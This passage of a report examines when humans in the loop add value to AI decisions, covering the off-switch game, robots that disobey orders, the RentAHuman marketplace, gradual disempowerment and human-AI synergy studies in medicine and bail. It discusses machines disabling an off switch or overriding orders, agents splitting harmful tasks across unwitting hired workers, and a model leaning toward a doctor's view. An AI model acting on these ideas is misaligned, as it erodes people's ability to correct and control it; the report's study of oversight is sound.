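where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β at 10, the person chooses wrongly about 48% of the time when 1 unit is at stake, 27% of the time when 10 units are at stake, and almost never when 100 are. That is plausible for someone who understands the situation and is careless about trifles. It does not describe the Dutch officials who reviewed flagged benefit claims, because higher stakes could not have given them the information they lacked.

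Sometimes a machine should not offer an off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear, and the toddler would not know when to stop it.

A machine made very unsure for the sake of safety, so that it always asks, is less useful because it cannot tell which actions are worth proposing. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. More uncertainty than that gave it a stronger reason to ask but reduced its value, and the reduction was steeper when it had more actions to choose from.

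The game also leaves out an option that real systems have. Its machine can either wait for permission or bypass the person, and Benavoli and colleagues interpret any failure to defer as disabling the off switch. But a system can act without asking and still leave the switch working, which puts the person on the loop. The result that a confident machine should not ask therefore applies more to humans in the loop than to humans on it. Waiting for permission delays every action, whereas a working switch adds little delay until someone uses it. A switch that the machine cannot access would also protect people when the machine's estimate of their reliability is wrong.

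Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another limit. In their game, the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what the person wants. If it had other sources, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more from them, and then decide for itself.

### When to disobey

The person in the off-switch game can only permit or stop a single action. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) considers a person who gives a robot a series of orders, any of which it may disobey. The robot uses the orders to work out what the person wants. If the person always gives the best order, the robot should obey. If the person sometimes errs, a robot with an accurate model of that person can do better than one that always obeys. It gradually learns to tell the person's mistakes from their preferences, and eventually follows only the orders that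 serve the person best. For example, a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

The robot can gain most by disobeying people who err often, although it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are poorer evidence of it. Disobeying is risky because the robot's model of the person may be wrong. For example, designers might program a delivery robot to assume that people care only about speed and cost. If its owner orders it to take a slower, more expensive route to avoid passing a school at closing time, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and ignore it, because no weighting of speed and cost would make that route the best one.

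Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model omits something people care about disobeys too often, and may do worse than a robot that always obeys. If its model includes irrelevant considerations instead, it obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys. They therefore recommend giving robots models with too many considerations rather than too few. They also recommend estimating preferences in a way that makes the robot follow a person's first order whenever some set of preferences could explain it. A robot that still disobeys many first orders probably has a faulty model and should go back to obeying.

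The same caution applies to a system that learns when to ignore its reviewers. A caseworker's override may look like an error because the system has no variable for the caseworker's reason. If developers use such overrides to lower the system's estimate of the caseworker's accuracy, the system will request their review less often in the cases where it lacks relevant information.

### Whose costs and whose benefits

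In these models, every human reviewer is both a cost and a source of value, and the two should be weighed together. An expensive specialist may be well worth the fee in only 200 of 1,000 cases, and can stop being worth it even in those just because a cheaper AI model has become available.

But someone has to decide which losses to count in the comparison. Suppose an insurer's system is about to refuse a claim, and there is a 20% chance that the refusal is wrong. A claims adjuster could find out for certain for $20. A wrong refusal costs the claimant $5,000, but it costs the insurer only $50 on average because few claimants appeal. For the insurer, the review costs $20 and saves $10 on average, so the system should not defer to the adjuster. But the review also saves the claimant $1,000 on average, and if that is counted, the system should defer. The formula is correct in both cases, but the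 answer depends on which losses the insurer chooses to include.

Legitimacy raises the same problem. A designer could reduce c(x) for decisions in which people reasonably want a human hearing, so that the system would defer to a human even when the human was somewhat less accurate. But the organisation that sets the reduction would usually also pay for the hearings.

The formula also has no separate place for the reviewer's interests. It represents a content moderator as an error rate and a price. If the system sends the moderator the most disturbing posts because they are the hardest to classify, the effect on the moderator counts only if it raises wages or causes mistakes. The arithmetic is nearly the same in the off-switch game, but there the person the machine consults is also the person it serves, and determines what the aims are, whereas the moderator is a resource for achieving someone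 else's aims.

### RentAHuman

In Doctorow's reverse centaur, a person serves as the body for a machine's head. RentAHuman, an online marketplace that opened in February 2026, offers something close to this. AI agents can search for people by skill, location and price, post a task, and pay once it is done. Agents can connect to the marketplace through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI systems to use outside tools, so they can book a person through the same kind of connection they use to operate software. The tasks include checking that a shop exists at a given address, holding up a sign for a photograph, and finding a tree that needs water and watering it.

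The site claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks. *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary in JURIST, reports that it claimed more than 776,000 by July. Both figures come from the platform and count people who signed up, not people who found work. The commentary's author, an Iranian lawyer, joined out of curiosity and learned while registering that tasks were not available in his country.

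Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February, about one for every 1,800 registered workers, though some tasks had room for hundreds of people. Posters had marked 37 tasks as completed, but 35 of those had no record of a worker filling a place. One of the researchers applied for a task to follow an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. The count covers only the site's first two weeks and may miss direct bookings, but it gives little sign of a busy market.

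It is also unclear how much of the hiring was done by AI agents. About a third of the tasks came through channels built for software and the rest through the ordinary website, but a person can use a software channel and a program can operate a browser. Workers could not tell whether a poster was an AI agent, because the site labelled the poster as human in 300 of the 303 tasks, including all those that came through software channels.

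The workers on RentAHuman resemble humans in the loop because an action can't take effect without them. They can refuse a task that seems suspicious, but JURIST describes how an agent could divide a harmful project into errands that look innocent. One worker notes when a certain person leaves a building in the morning, another photographs an address, and a third records which car is parked outside at night. Together they have tracked someone's movements without any of them knowing enough to object. If one worker refuses, the agent can ask many others. Being necessary for a task gives people little control over it if they can't see its purpose and others can easily replace them.

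The commentary adds that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person, so it cannot be a party to a contract. Someone has to be legally responsible for the agent, whether its developer, the owner of the account or the platform, and it is not clear which of them a worker who has not been paid could sue.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply a similar thought to whole societies. They argue that governments, markets and cultures treat people reasonably well partly because they cannot function without them. AI could remove that reason without any machine ever seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

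1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People influence these institutions deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them just by being needed, as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
3. If AI takes over those roles, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate acts lose force too. A strike achieves little if the employer can replace the strikers with software.
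4. Institutions already reward some things that harm people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Losses spread from one area to another, because companies can use their wealth to shape laws and opinion.
6. People could end up permanently unable to influence what happens to them, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

Their most concrete evidence for the second step is the rentier state, a country whose government relies largely on income such as oil revenue. Because such a government depends less on taxes, it has less reason to answer to its citizens. They also point out that even dictators need police and soldiers, who may refuse to carry out an order. A government with automated forces would not face that risk.

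If the argument is right, the price comparison leaves out a harm that no single employer has reason to count. Suppose replacing a worker saves a company $10,000 a year but weakens the public's influence, and that this does $15,000 of harm spread over a million people, or one and a half cents each. The company gains and nobody loses enough to object, but after many such decisions everyone may be worse off. These figures are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real harm.

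One reply is that people have worried about machines replacing workers since the industrial revolution, and new kinds of work have always appeared. Kulveit and colleagues answer that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people the more complex ones, whereas AI may eventually do those too. Much of their argument depends on this forecast. RentAHuman exists because software still needs people to go to places and handle objects. If that need lasts, people will keep some influence, though less where many compete for each task.

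People could also live well without being needed if governments taxed AI profits and shared them out. Kulveit and colleagues respond that this would make citizens depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. Rentier states, which get much of their income from sources such as oil, don't settle how serious this problem would be. Norway has large oil revenues and is still a democracy, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government has other sources of money. But Norway had those institutions before it found oil, and its government still relies on its citizens to work, pay taxes and staff the state. No country has yet had a government that needed its people for almost nothing.

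Others may hope that institutions will keep one another in check, or that people will notice the danger and act together. Kulveit and colleagues reply that influence between institutions can weaken these checks as well as strengthen them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. They add that companies and countries that hold back from using AI risk losing to those that don't. These replies show that resistance would be difficult, but not that it would fail. Many governments eventually restricted tobacco despite opposition from a rich industry.

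The argument gives a reason to keep people in the loop even where they don't improve accuracy, because an institution that needs people's consent has to take some account of them. But a rule requiring human approval preserves that influence only if the approvers can refuse and their refusal has consequences. The Polish clerks' signatures gave them very little influence over the employment service. Kulveit and colleagues themselves doubt that people could closely supervise AI labour, because they expect it to be too fast, extensive and complex. They propose measuring, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Employment figures might not reflect a change in that fraction if companies kept paying people to approve decisions they no longer influenced.

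## Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. On average, people with AI did clearly better than people alone. But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, the combination did clearly worse on average than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The clinicians in Goldberg's study showed the same pattern of augmentation without synergy.

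### Why a study must test the AI alone

Suppose doctors diagnose 70% of cases correctly on their own and 80% with an AI system. If the AI alone is right in 75% of cases, doctors and the AI together get five more cases in every 100 right than the AI would. If the AI alone is right in 90%, the hospital loses ten correct diagnoses in every 100 by letting doctors make the final decision, and it also pays for their time. Readers can't tell which of these is the case if a study reports only the 70% and the 80%.

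Most studies report only those two figures. Of the 1,955 results, only 171, from 54 experiments, allow a test of synergy. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* defends the usual practice, arguing that medicine needs evidence on whether physicians with AI outperform physicians alone, because regulators require human oversight and AI has a supporting role. That is reasonable for a hospital that isn't allowed to let the AI decide. But a legislature considering whether to require the doctor's approval needs to know what the doctor adds to the AI, which augmentation doesn't measure.

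Experiments measure performance in different units, such as correct answers, minutes or essay ratings. To combine their results, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result, after a slight correction for small samples, is called Hedges' g. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gap of 5 points.

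In the 2026 analysis, g for augmentation was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 70% of people working without it. For synergy, g was −0.35 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). On the test just described, the combination would score 3.5 points below the better of the two working alone. The difference between the two values of g doesn't measure how far the AI was ahead of people, because they come from largely different experiments.

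Eight of the 54 experiments were outliers. Without them, the average effect for synergy was smaller but still clearly negative (g = −0.20). Results also varied between experiments much more than chance would explain, so the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or office. Some combinations do beat both the person and the AI working alone.

### When the person is the better of the two

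An earlier analysis suggests that the answer depends on whether people or the AI perform better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, mostly with older kinds of AI. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. The overall pattern was similar, with the combination beating people alone (augmentation, g = 0.64) but doing worse than the better of the two (synergy, g = −0.23). The combination beat both where people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone where the AI was better (g = −0.54).

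Two tasks from one of the studies illustrate the split. Both used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI with the same accuracy.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A rough calculation shows how differently people used the same quality of advice. The assumptions are that people's own errors were unrelated to the AI's, and that the pair was right whenever both partners would have been right and wrong whenever both would have been wrong. With the hotel reviews, only one partner would then have been right in about 48% of cases. Participants would have got 69% of these cases right by always siding with the AI, but they got only about 60% right. With the birds, only one partner would have been right in about 36% of cases. Participants would have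 got 61% of these right by always trusting themselves, and they got about 86% right.

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. Someone who recognises a bird may know that they recognise it, whereas someone guessing about a hotel review may not be able to tell whether their guess is good. Part of the result could also arise because the person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. People who rely too heavily on their own opinion lose less accuracy when that opinion is usually better than the AI's. But the bird participants could not have scored above 81% just by sticking to their own answers, so they must have had some sense of when to defer to the AI.

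*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an experiment in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model alone and people working alone. On factual questions, participants were less likely to answer correctly when the conversation went beyond one turn. Much of their advantage may therefore have come from answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer to the rest, which requires no skill at catching the model's errors.

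Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, knows which ones they are, and otherwise accepts the AI's answer. If the AI is right 70% of the time on every kind of question, the pair is right 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 79% of the time, a gain of 9 points over the AI alone. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the pair is right 96.5% of the time, a gain of 1.5 points. The gain equals the share of questions that the person knows and the AI gets wrong, so it shrinks as the AI gets more of those questions right.

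Recchia and his co-authors also tested people on questions mostly outside their knowledge, with a model that was right 75% of the time. Neither of the two aids they tried gave an overall advantage, though reading arguments for both possible answers helped when the model was wrong. In a second study, participants who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

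The 2024 split supports the critics' expectation that people will usually make a system worse if an organisation automates tasks that machines already do better. Relying on the other half of the split, the gain of 0.46 where people were stronger, would be risky for newer systems. In the 2026 analysis, combinations beat people alone by a wide margin where the AI was stronger, but not where the person was stronger. When the person is stronger, synergy means beating the person alone. Generative AI may therefore give less help than older systems did to people who outperform it.

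There is also no steady trend over time. Recchia and colleagues point out that the 2022 and 2023 studies in the earlier analysis showed no overall effect. The later analysis's figure of −0.35 is lower than both that result and the earlier analysis's average, but the two analyses cover different tasks as well as different AI systems.

### Explanations and feedback

In the 2024 analysis, neither explanations nor statements of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to augmentation or synergy, although designers often hope that explanations will help reviewers catch more errors. Vaccaro and her co-authors suggested that researchers focus less on both features. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with greater augmentation, but there was no corresponding finding for synergy.

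One possible reason is that a language model can explain its answer in ordinary sentences, which can teach a person something about the case. That would help someone who didn't know the answer, but a fluent explanation of a wrong answer might be just as convincing. The link could also be due to chance, because the researchers tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests. Experiments with explanations may also differ from the others in ways that account for the link.

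*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for the poor results. It reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and finds that the typical study gave people a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with feedback. Participants who never learn the correct answers have little chance to find out when the AI is reliable.

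The g for synergy was −0.31 when people had explanations without feedback and +0.30 when they had both, although the second estimate rested on only 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies randomly varied whether participants received feedback, so other differences between the experiments could explain its apparent benefit. Berger and his co-authors examined case-by-case data from three studies and found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals to learn from.

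This is more encouraging for some jobs than for others. Someone who forecasts demand for a shop learns within days whether the AI was right, but a bail judge may never find out. Studies with feedback may show what reviewers could achieve in a well-designed job, but many reviewers' actual jobs may be closer to the studies without it.

### Dividing the task

Both analyses suggest that people and AI do better when each handles a different part of the work. The evidence was thin in 2024, when only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance. Their average g for synergy was 0.22, with an interval wide enough to include a substantial loss. By 2026 there were more such experiments, and dividing the work was associated with greater augmentation and synergy. This was again one of many exploratory comparisons, but there is a good reason to expect the result. When both partners answer the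 whole question and the person chooses between their answers, the person has to know which is right, a problem that arises less often if they divide the work sensibly.

A similar reason may explain why the 2024 analysis found better results for creative tasks than for decisions. When people chose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (g = +0.19), but this estimate came from only 34 results and was not clearly above zero. A writer, for example, can supply the idea and leave the routine paragraphs to the AI. Approving or rejecting a benefit claim is a decision task, so the better figure for creative work is little evidence that a human in the loop adds value there.

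A system can also use a person's judgement without giving them the final decision. Berger and colleagues note that synergy is well documented when a formula combines independent judgements from people and AI. In *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* (2026), senior clinicians looked at scans of fetal brains, gave a diagnosis and stated their confidence in it. A formula then gave equal weight to their confidence and the AI's probability. The clinicians were right 96.8% of the time, the AI about 97%, and the formula 98.1%. For junior clinicians, who scored 90.1% alone, the formula gave the AI 70% of the weight.

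The formula's lead over the AI amounts to about one case in 100, so this study alone is weak evidence. The principle is still sound, because averaging can cancel some errors when the clinician and the AI make different ones, and the clinician doesn't have to work out when to defer to the AI. Critics of human discretion would leave clinicians this role of supplying a judgment for the formula to use. The arrangement is less suited to those who want a person to answer for the decision, since no person makes it.

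### Doctors with AI

Medicine has some of the most careful experiments, and they include professionals rather than online volunteers. Nikhil Agarwal, Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues ran a randomised study in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays. The AI alone did better than 78% of them on the ranking measure used earlier for pretrial risk tools, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, which reports a lecture by Rajpurkar. But AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' performance on average.

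The radiologists gave the AI's output less weight than it deserved, which the researchers call automation neglect. The opposite error, automation bias, can occur in the same hospital. Assistance worked best when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and it did harm when the AI was unsure. Rajpurkar proposed a form of deferral in which the AI reads the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure.

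The best-known trial with a language model is now mostly of historical interest. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to work through written cases with either their usual reference tools or those tools plus GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that each physician had an hour for up to six cases and was graded on reasoning and next steps as well as diagnosis. The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

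*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, notes that these results were imprecise. The true effect of access to GPT-4 could plausibly have been anywhere from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, and GPT-4's lead over physicians without it anywhere from 2 to 30 points. Goh's team suggested that the physicians had written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test any of these explanations.

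In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the collaboration, using the same cases and scoring. They customised GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis, compare it with the doctor's, and summarise where the two agreed and disagreed. Among the 70 doctors who took part, those who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who formed their own opinion first scored 75% before seeing the AI's advice and 82% after.

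The AI alone scored 90% according to the trial's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither group of doctors differed significantly from it, but the AI's score came from only 30 answers, too few to establish that the doctors matched it. A better workflow brought doctors close to the AI, but the trial gives no evidence that they added anything to it. The transcripts also suggested that the AI leaned towards the doctor's opinion when it saw that first, despite an instruction to analyse the case independently, which would make it less likely to correct the doctor's mistakes.

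The most informative recent trial, *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), recruited 97 physicians and trainees, most of them French kidney specialists. They made 556 assessments of difficult written cases and could list three diagnoses for each. Their lists included the right diagnosis in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. GPT-5 alone got 77.1%.

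| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cases, GPT-4, 2024 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| General cases, customised GPT-4, 2025 | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Kidney cases, GPT-5, 2026 | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The kidney trial also shows how the AI's advantage was lost. In 178 assessments, the participant was wrong at first and then saw a correct suggestion. Participants changed to the right answer in 85 of these but did not in the other 93. Bad advice did far less damage, since only one of 69 initially correct answers became wrong after an incorrect suggestion. In the break-even rule, the 93 rejected corrections count towards *f*, the share of the machine's correct outputs that end up wrong. Most of this harm came from doctors keeping their own mistakes, as in the endoscopy study at the beginning of this report.

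The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. Before seeing the AI's suggestion, participants in the AI group were right in 25.4% of cases, compared with 37.2% in the control group, which never saw one. The AI group may have put less effort into a first answer they expected to revise. Their rise to 57.5% after seeing the suggestion would then overstate how much it helped, so the 20-point gap between their final score and the control group's is the fairer estimate. The control group also worked without reference tools, unlike the control group in Goh's study.

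Doctors still outperform AI in some comparisons. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025), experts beat a specially trained model on all four parts of a task based on 200 hospital cases. The model's help did not make them better at diagnosis, but they improved by 10.7% at recognising when the evidence was uncertain, by 14.6% at explaining a diagnosis, and by 26.3% at explaining the uncertainty. On those three parts, the experts and the model together did better than either alone, as we would expect from the 2024 analysis.

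Harm from wrong AI advice is easy to overlook in written cases, because the AI usually gets them right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) examined this harm in 260 spoken consultations between 13 family doctors and simulated patients. The doctors listed the right diagnosis in 62.3% of cases without the AI assistant and 74.6% with it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time.

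Automation bias explains at most part of that result. The experimenters also recorded what the assistant would have suggested in the consultations where doctors couldn't see it, and those doctors made the same mistake as the assistant 38.8% of the time. Seeing the bad suggestion therefore added at most about 17 percentage points, and the sample was too small to rule out chance. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

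Pooling the medical trials doesn't yet help much. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible peer-reviewed studies, but only two could be combined to estimate diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were an estimated 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, too wide to show whether the model helped or hurt. In the studies that tested clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, clinicians with AI did not consistently beat AI alone.

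A 2026 article, described by the medical information service epocrates, argues that AI alone may soon provide better care than doctors, or than AI under doctors' control, at five basic cognitive tasks. Two of its four authors have commercial positions in autonomous care. The scores above are consistent with that forecast for written cases, but written cases remove the main advantage claimed for doctors. The doctor and the AI receive the same summary, so the doctor has none of the private information that Meehl's broken-leg example relies on, such as seeing that a patient looks much sicker than the notes suggest.

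Better answers may also not improve patients' health. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes a large trial in which a generative AI tool improved clinicians' decisions but did not significantly change patients' short-term outcomes. Studies of professionals using live systems, including those in breast screening, can examine such outcomes directly.

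### How far to trust the averages

AI agents carried out nearly all of the 2026 analysis. They gathered 15,495 records by following citations, kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and included 420 after checking the full papers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage as what they call a sanity check. A model from another company also rechecked 30 at each stage. Its decisions matched the agents' on 90% of abstracts and 83% of full papers, and it found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes it checked.

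A check of 30 papers found no extraction errors, but the true error rate could still be nearly one paper in ten. Even so, such errors are unlikely to explain the main result, because people did the 2024 analysis by hand on an almost entirely different set of studies and also found augmentation without synergy. The augmentation figure may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger benefits, which can happen when researchers publish small studies only if the results are impressive. There was no clear sign of this pattern for synergy.

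Comparing a combination with the better of two partners is also slightly biased against the combination. Suppose a person and an AI are each right 80% of the time in the long run, and an experiment measures each score with a standard error of 4 points. The higher score will average about 82.3%, because whichever partner scores higher has probably been lucky. A combination that is also right 80% of the time will therefore seem, on average, about 2.3 points worse than the better partner. This bias nearly disappears when one partner is much better than the other, so it can't explain the gaps in the kidney trial, but it may explain some of the small losses elsewhere.

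An employer who wants to use only the better of the two must also know which one is better. Most employers have not tested their AI system on their own cases. For them, using both may be a sensible way to avoid choosing the worse one. In the hotel-review task, the combination scored 4 points lower than the AI alone, while people alone scored 18 points lower.

The biggest omissions are the other two kinds of value, preventing rare grave errors and providing legitimacy. If a grave error occurs once in 1,000 cases, about 97% of participants in a 30-case session will never see one. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) accept that including people in radiology or bail decisions may be worthwhile if they reduce rare, very serious errors, even when the AI is more accurate on average. We cannot tell from their g whether people do this. On legitimacy, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Addressing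 the Synergy Gap* that evaluations should also cover whether someone can be held accountable for a decision and whether the process preserves people's autonomy or reduces them to rubber-stamping.

Anyone who defends a human reviewer on grounds of accuracy therefore needs stronger evidence than these averages, especially where the AI is already better than the reviewer. The averages mostly don't test whether a reviewer is worth having to catch rare failures.

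### An experiment that would settle more of it

A better experiment would use a real task, such as assessing disability claims, and the officials who normally do it. It would assign claims at random to four arrangements:

- an official working with the usual tools;
- the AI deciding alone;
- an official who sees the AI's answer and has the last word;
- a system that decides the cases it is confident about and passes the others to an official.

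To avoid harming anyone, the agency could record the AI's solo decisions without acting on them. An independent panel would determine the right answer for a random sample of claims from every arrangement, without knowing who had decided each one. Without this review, the agency would learn little about claimants who were wrongly refused and never appealed. Officials would still hold interviews and make phone calls, so any private information they had could improve their decisions.

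The experiment would need about 3,200 claims per arrangement to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing 92% accuracy from 90%, and more if decisions by the same official tend to be similar. It should also run for months, because officials need time to learn the system's weaknesses and their attention may fade. Half of the officials, chosen at random, should receive regular feedback, which would test the idea that Berger's team could only infer from existing studies.

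To measure protection against grave errors, the experimenters would plant some among the cases. If reviewers caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 30% to 50%. The low end would just exceed the catch rate of about 29% needed to justify the reviewer in the earlier example, which had one very costly error per 1,000 cases and included the cost of review. Planted errors can only represent failures that somebody has thought of, so this test would not measure an ability like Petrov's. The experimenters would also ask claimants, including those who lost, whether they understood the decision and had a fair chance to challenge it.

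If officials with the last word did less total harm than the AI alone, they would be adding value. If the system that sent officials only some cases did best, they would still be adding value, but by reviewing those cases rather than all of them. If the AI alone did best even on the planted errors, the case for keeping an official would depend on legitimacy and unforeseen failures. Since an upgrade to the AI could change the answer, the agency would need to keep sending a small random share of claims through each arrangement.

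## Do professionals improve on the algorithm in practice?

Few courts or agencies have run an experiment like that one, so much of what we know about professionals' overrides comes from decisions they made in their ordinary work. Those decisions raise the selective labels problem again, because nobody sees the result of the other choice. If a social worker decides not to investigate a family, nobody learns what an investigation would have prevented.

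Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, and different assumptions about this can completely change how judges compare with an algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked how many bail judges in one American city did worse than a risk score. The answer ranges from none, if every jailed defendant would have broken the conditions of release, to as many as 98%, if they would all have behaved well. In the latter case, those judges did worse because they jailed some defendants whom the algorithm would have safely released.

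Many field studies also never test the algorithm deciding alone, often because the law forbids it. They therefore measure only augmentation, and the result can be good even if the overrides do harm.

### Bail judges who override a score

The mid-Atlantic city was one of the first in the United States to adopt a pretrial risk tool. The tool gives points for facts such as age and criminal record, and recommends detaining about 16% of defendants. Judges may ignore it for any reason. Between October 2016 and March 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining, and detained 12% of those whom it recommended releasing.

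Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing outcomes from the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as the New York study led by Kleinberg did, but they used a different calculation. For example, if judges who release 80% of low-scoring defendants see 10% get into trouble, and judges who release 90% see 11%, extending the line suggests that 12% would get into trouble if all were released. That would also be the misconduct rate of an algorithm that releases exactly this group. The researchers repeated this for many cut-offs so that they could compare each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, which kept lenient judges from looking worse merely because they released more people.

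On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for similar defendants, and had similar experience and political affiliations, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference in their performance came from how they used facts not included in the score. The researchers trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from only the facts that the tool also had. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered must have been useful. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so their additional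 reasons were mostly noise.

In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges said they gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. In their decisions, the weaker judges also put too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of someone accused of a serious violent offence while on pretrial release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, although the case gave them almost no information about those defendants.

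This is good evidence against giving every judge in that city full discretion. It is weaker evidence about judges who question the defendant. The judges in the study usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes, so they had few of the advantages that defenders of human judgement describe. The method also extrapolates beyond the release rates of most judges, though several ways of extrapolating gave similar results.

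A court that wanted to keep discretion only for the best 10% of judges would struggle to identify them. The average judge handled about 610 cases and released about 500 defendants, of whom roughly 16% got into trouble. With so few cases, luck alone typically moves that percentage by about 1.6 points for a given judge, while the average gap between the judges and the algorithm was only 2.4 points. Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many judges beat the algorithm but could not reliably identify which ones.

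### Sentencing and the young defendant

The bail judges could lawfully consider only the risk of misconduct before trial. Sentencing judges may also consider what an offender deserves, so it is harder to call their overrides mistakes. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) studies Virginia, which added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s. The state hoped to keep low-risk offenders convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison.

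The score influenced judges. The tool recommended diversion, a sentence without jail or prison, for defendants who scored below a cut-off. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people whom the tool recommended diverting. Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing eligible defendants with ineligible ones, before and after the state adopted the tool. Imprisonment for nonviolent felonies did not fall overall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending did. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

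One reason was that the tool gave young people higher scores because they reoffend more, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimated how much harsher sentencing became for young defendants relative to older ones, and how much harsher it would have become if judges had always followed the tool.

| Relative increase for young defendants | With judges free to depart | With full compliance |
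|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | 4 points | 15 points |
| Sentence length | 12% | 53% |

By departing from the algorithm, the judges spared young defendants about three-quarters of the additional severity. This probably made the public somewhat less safe, since prison reduced reoffending on balance for up to seven years after sentencing. In the later journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that strict adherence would have lowered incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. They can't tell from their data whether that would have been a better policy. But the judges' leniency looks like an omitted payoff, an aim that the comparison with the algorithm leaves out. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that such aims led studies like the New York one to overestimate judges' errors.

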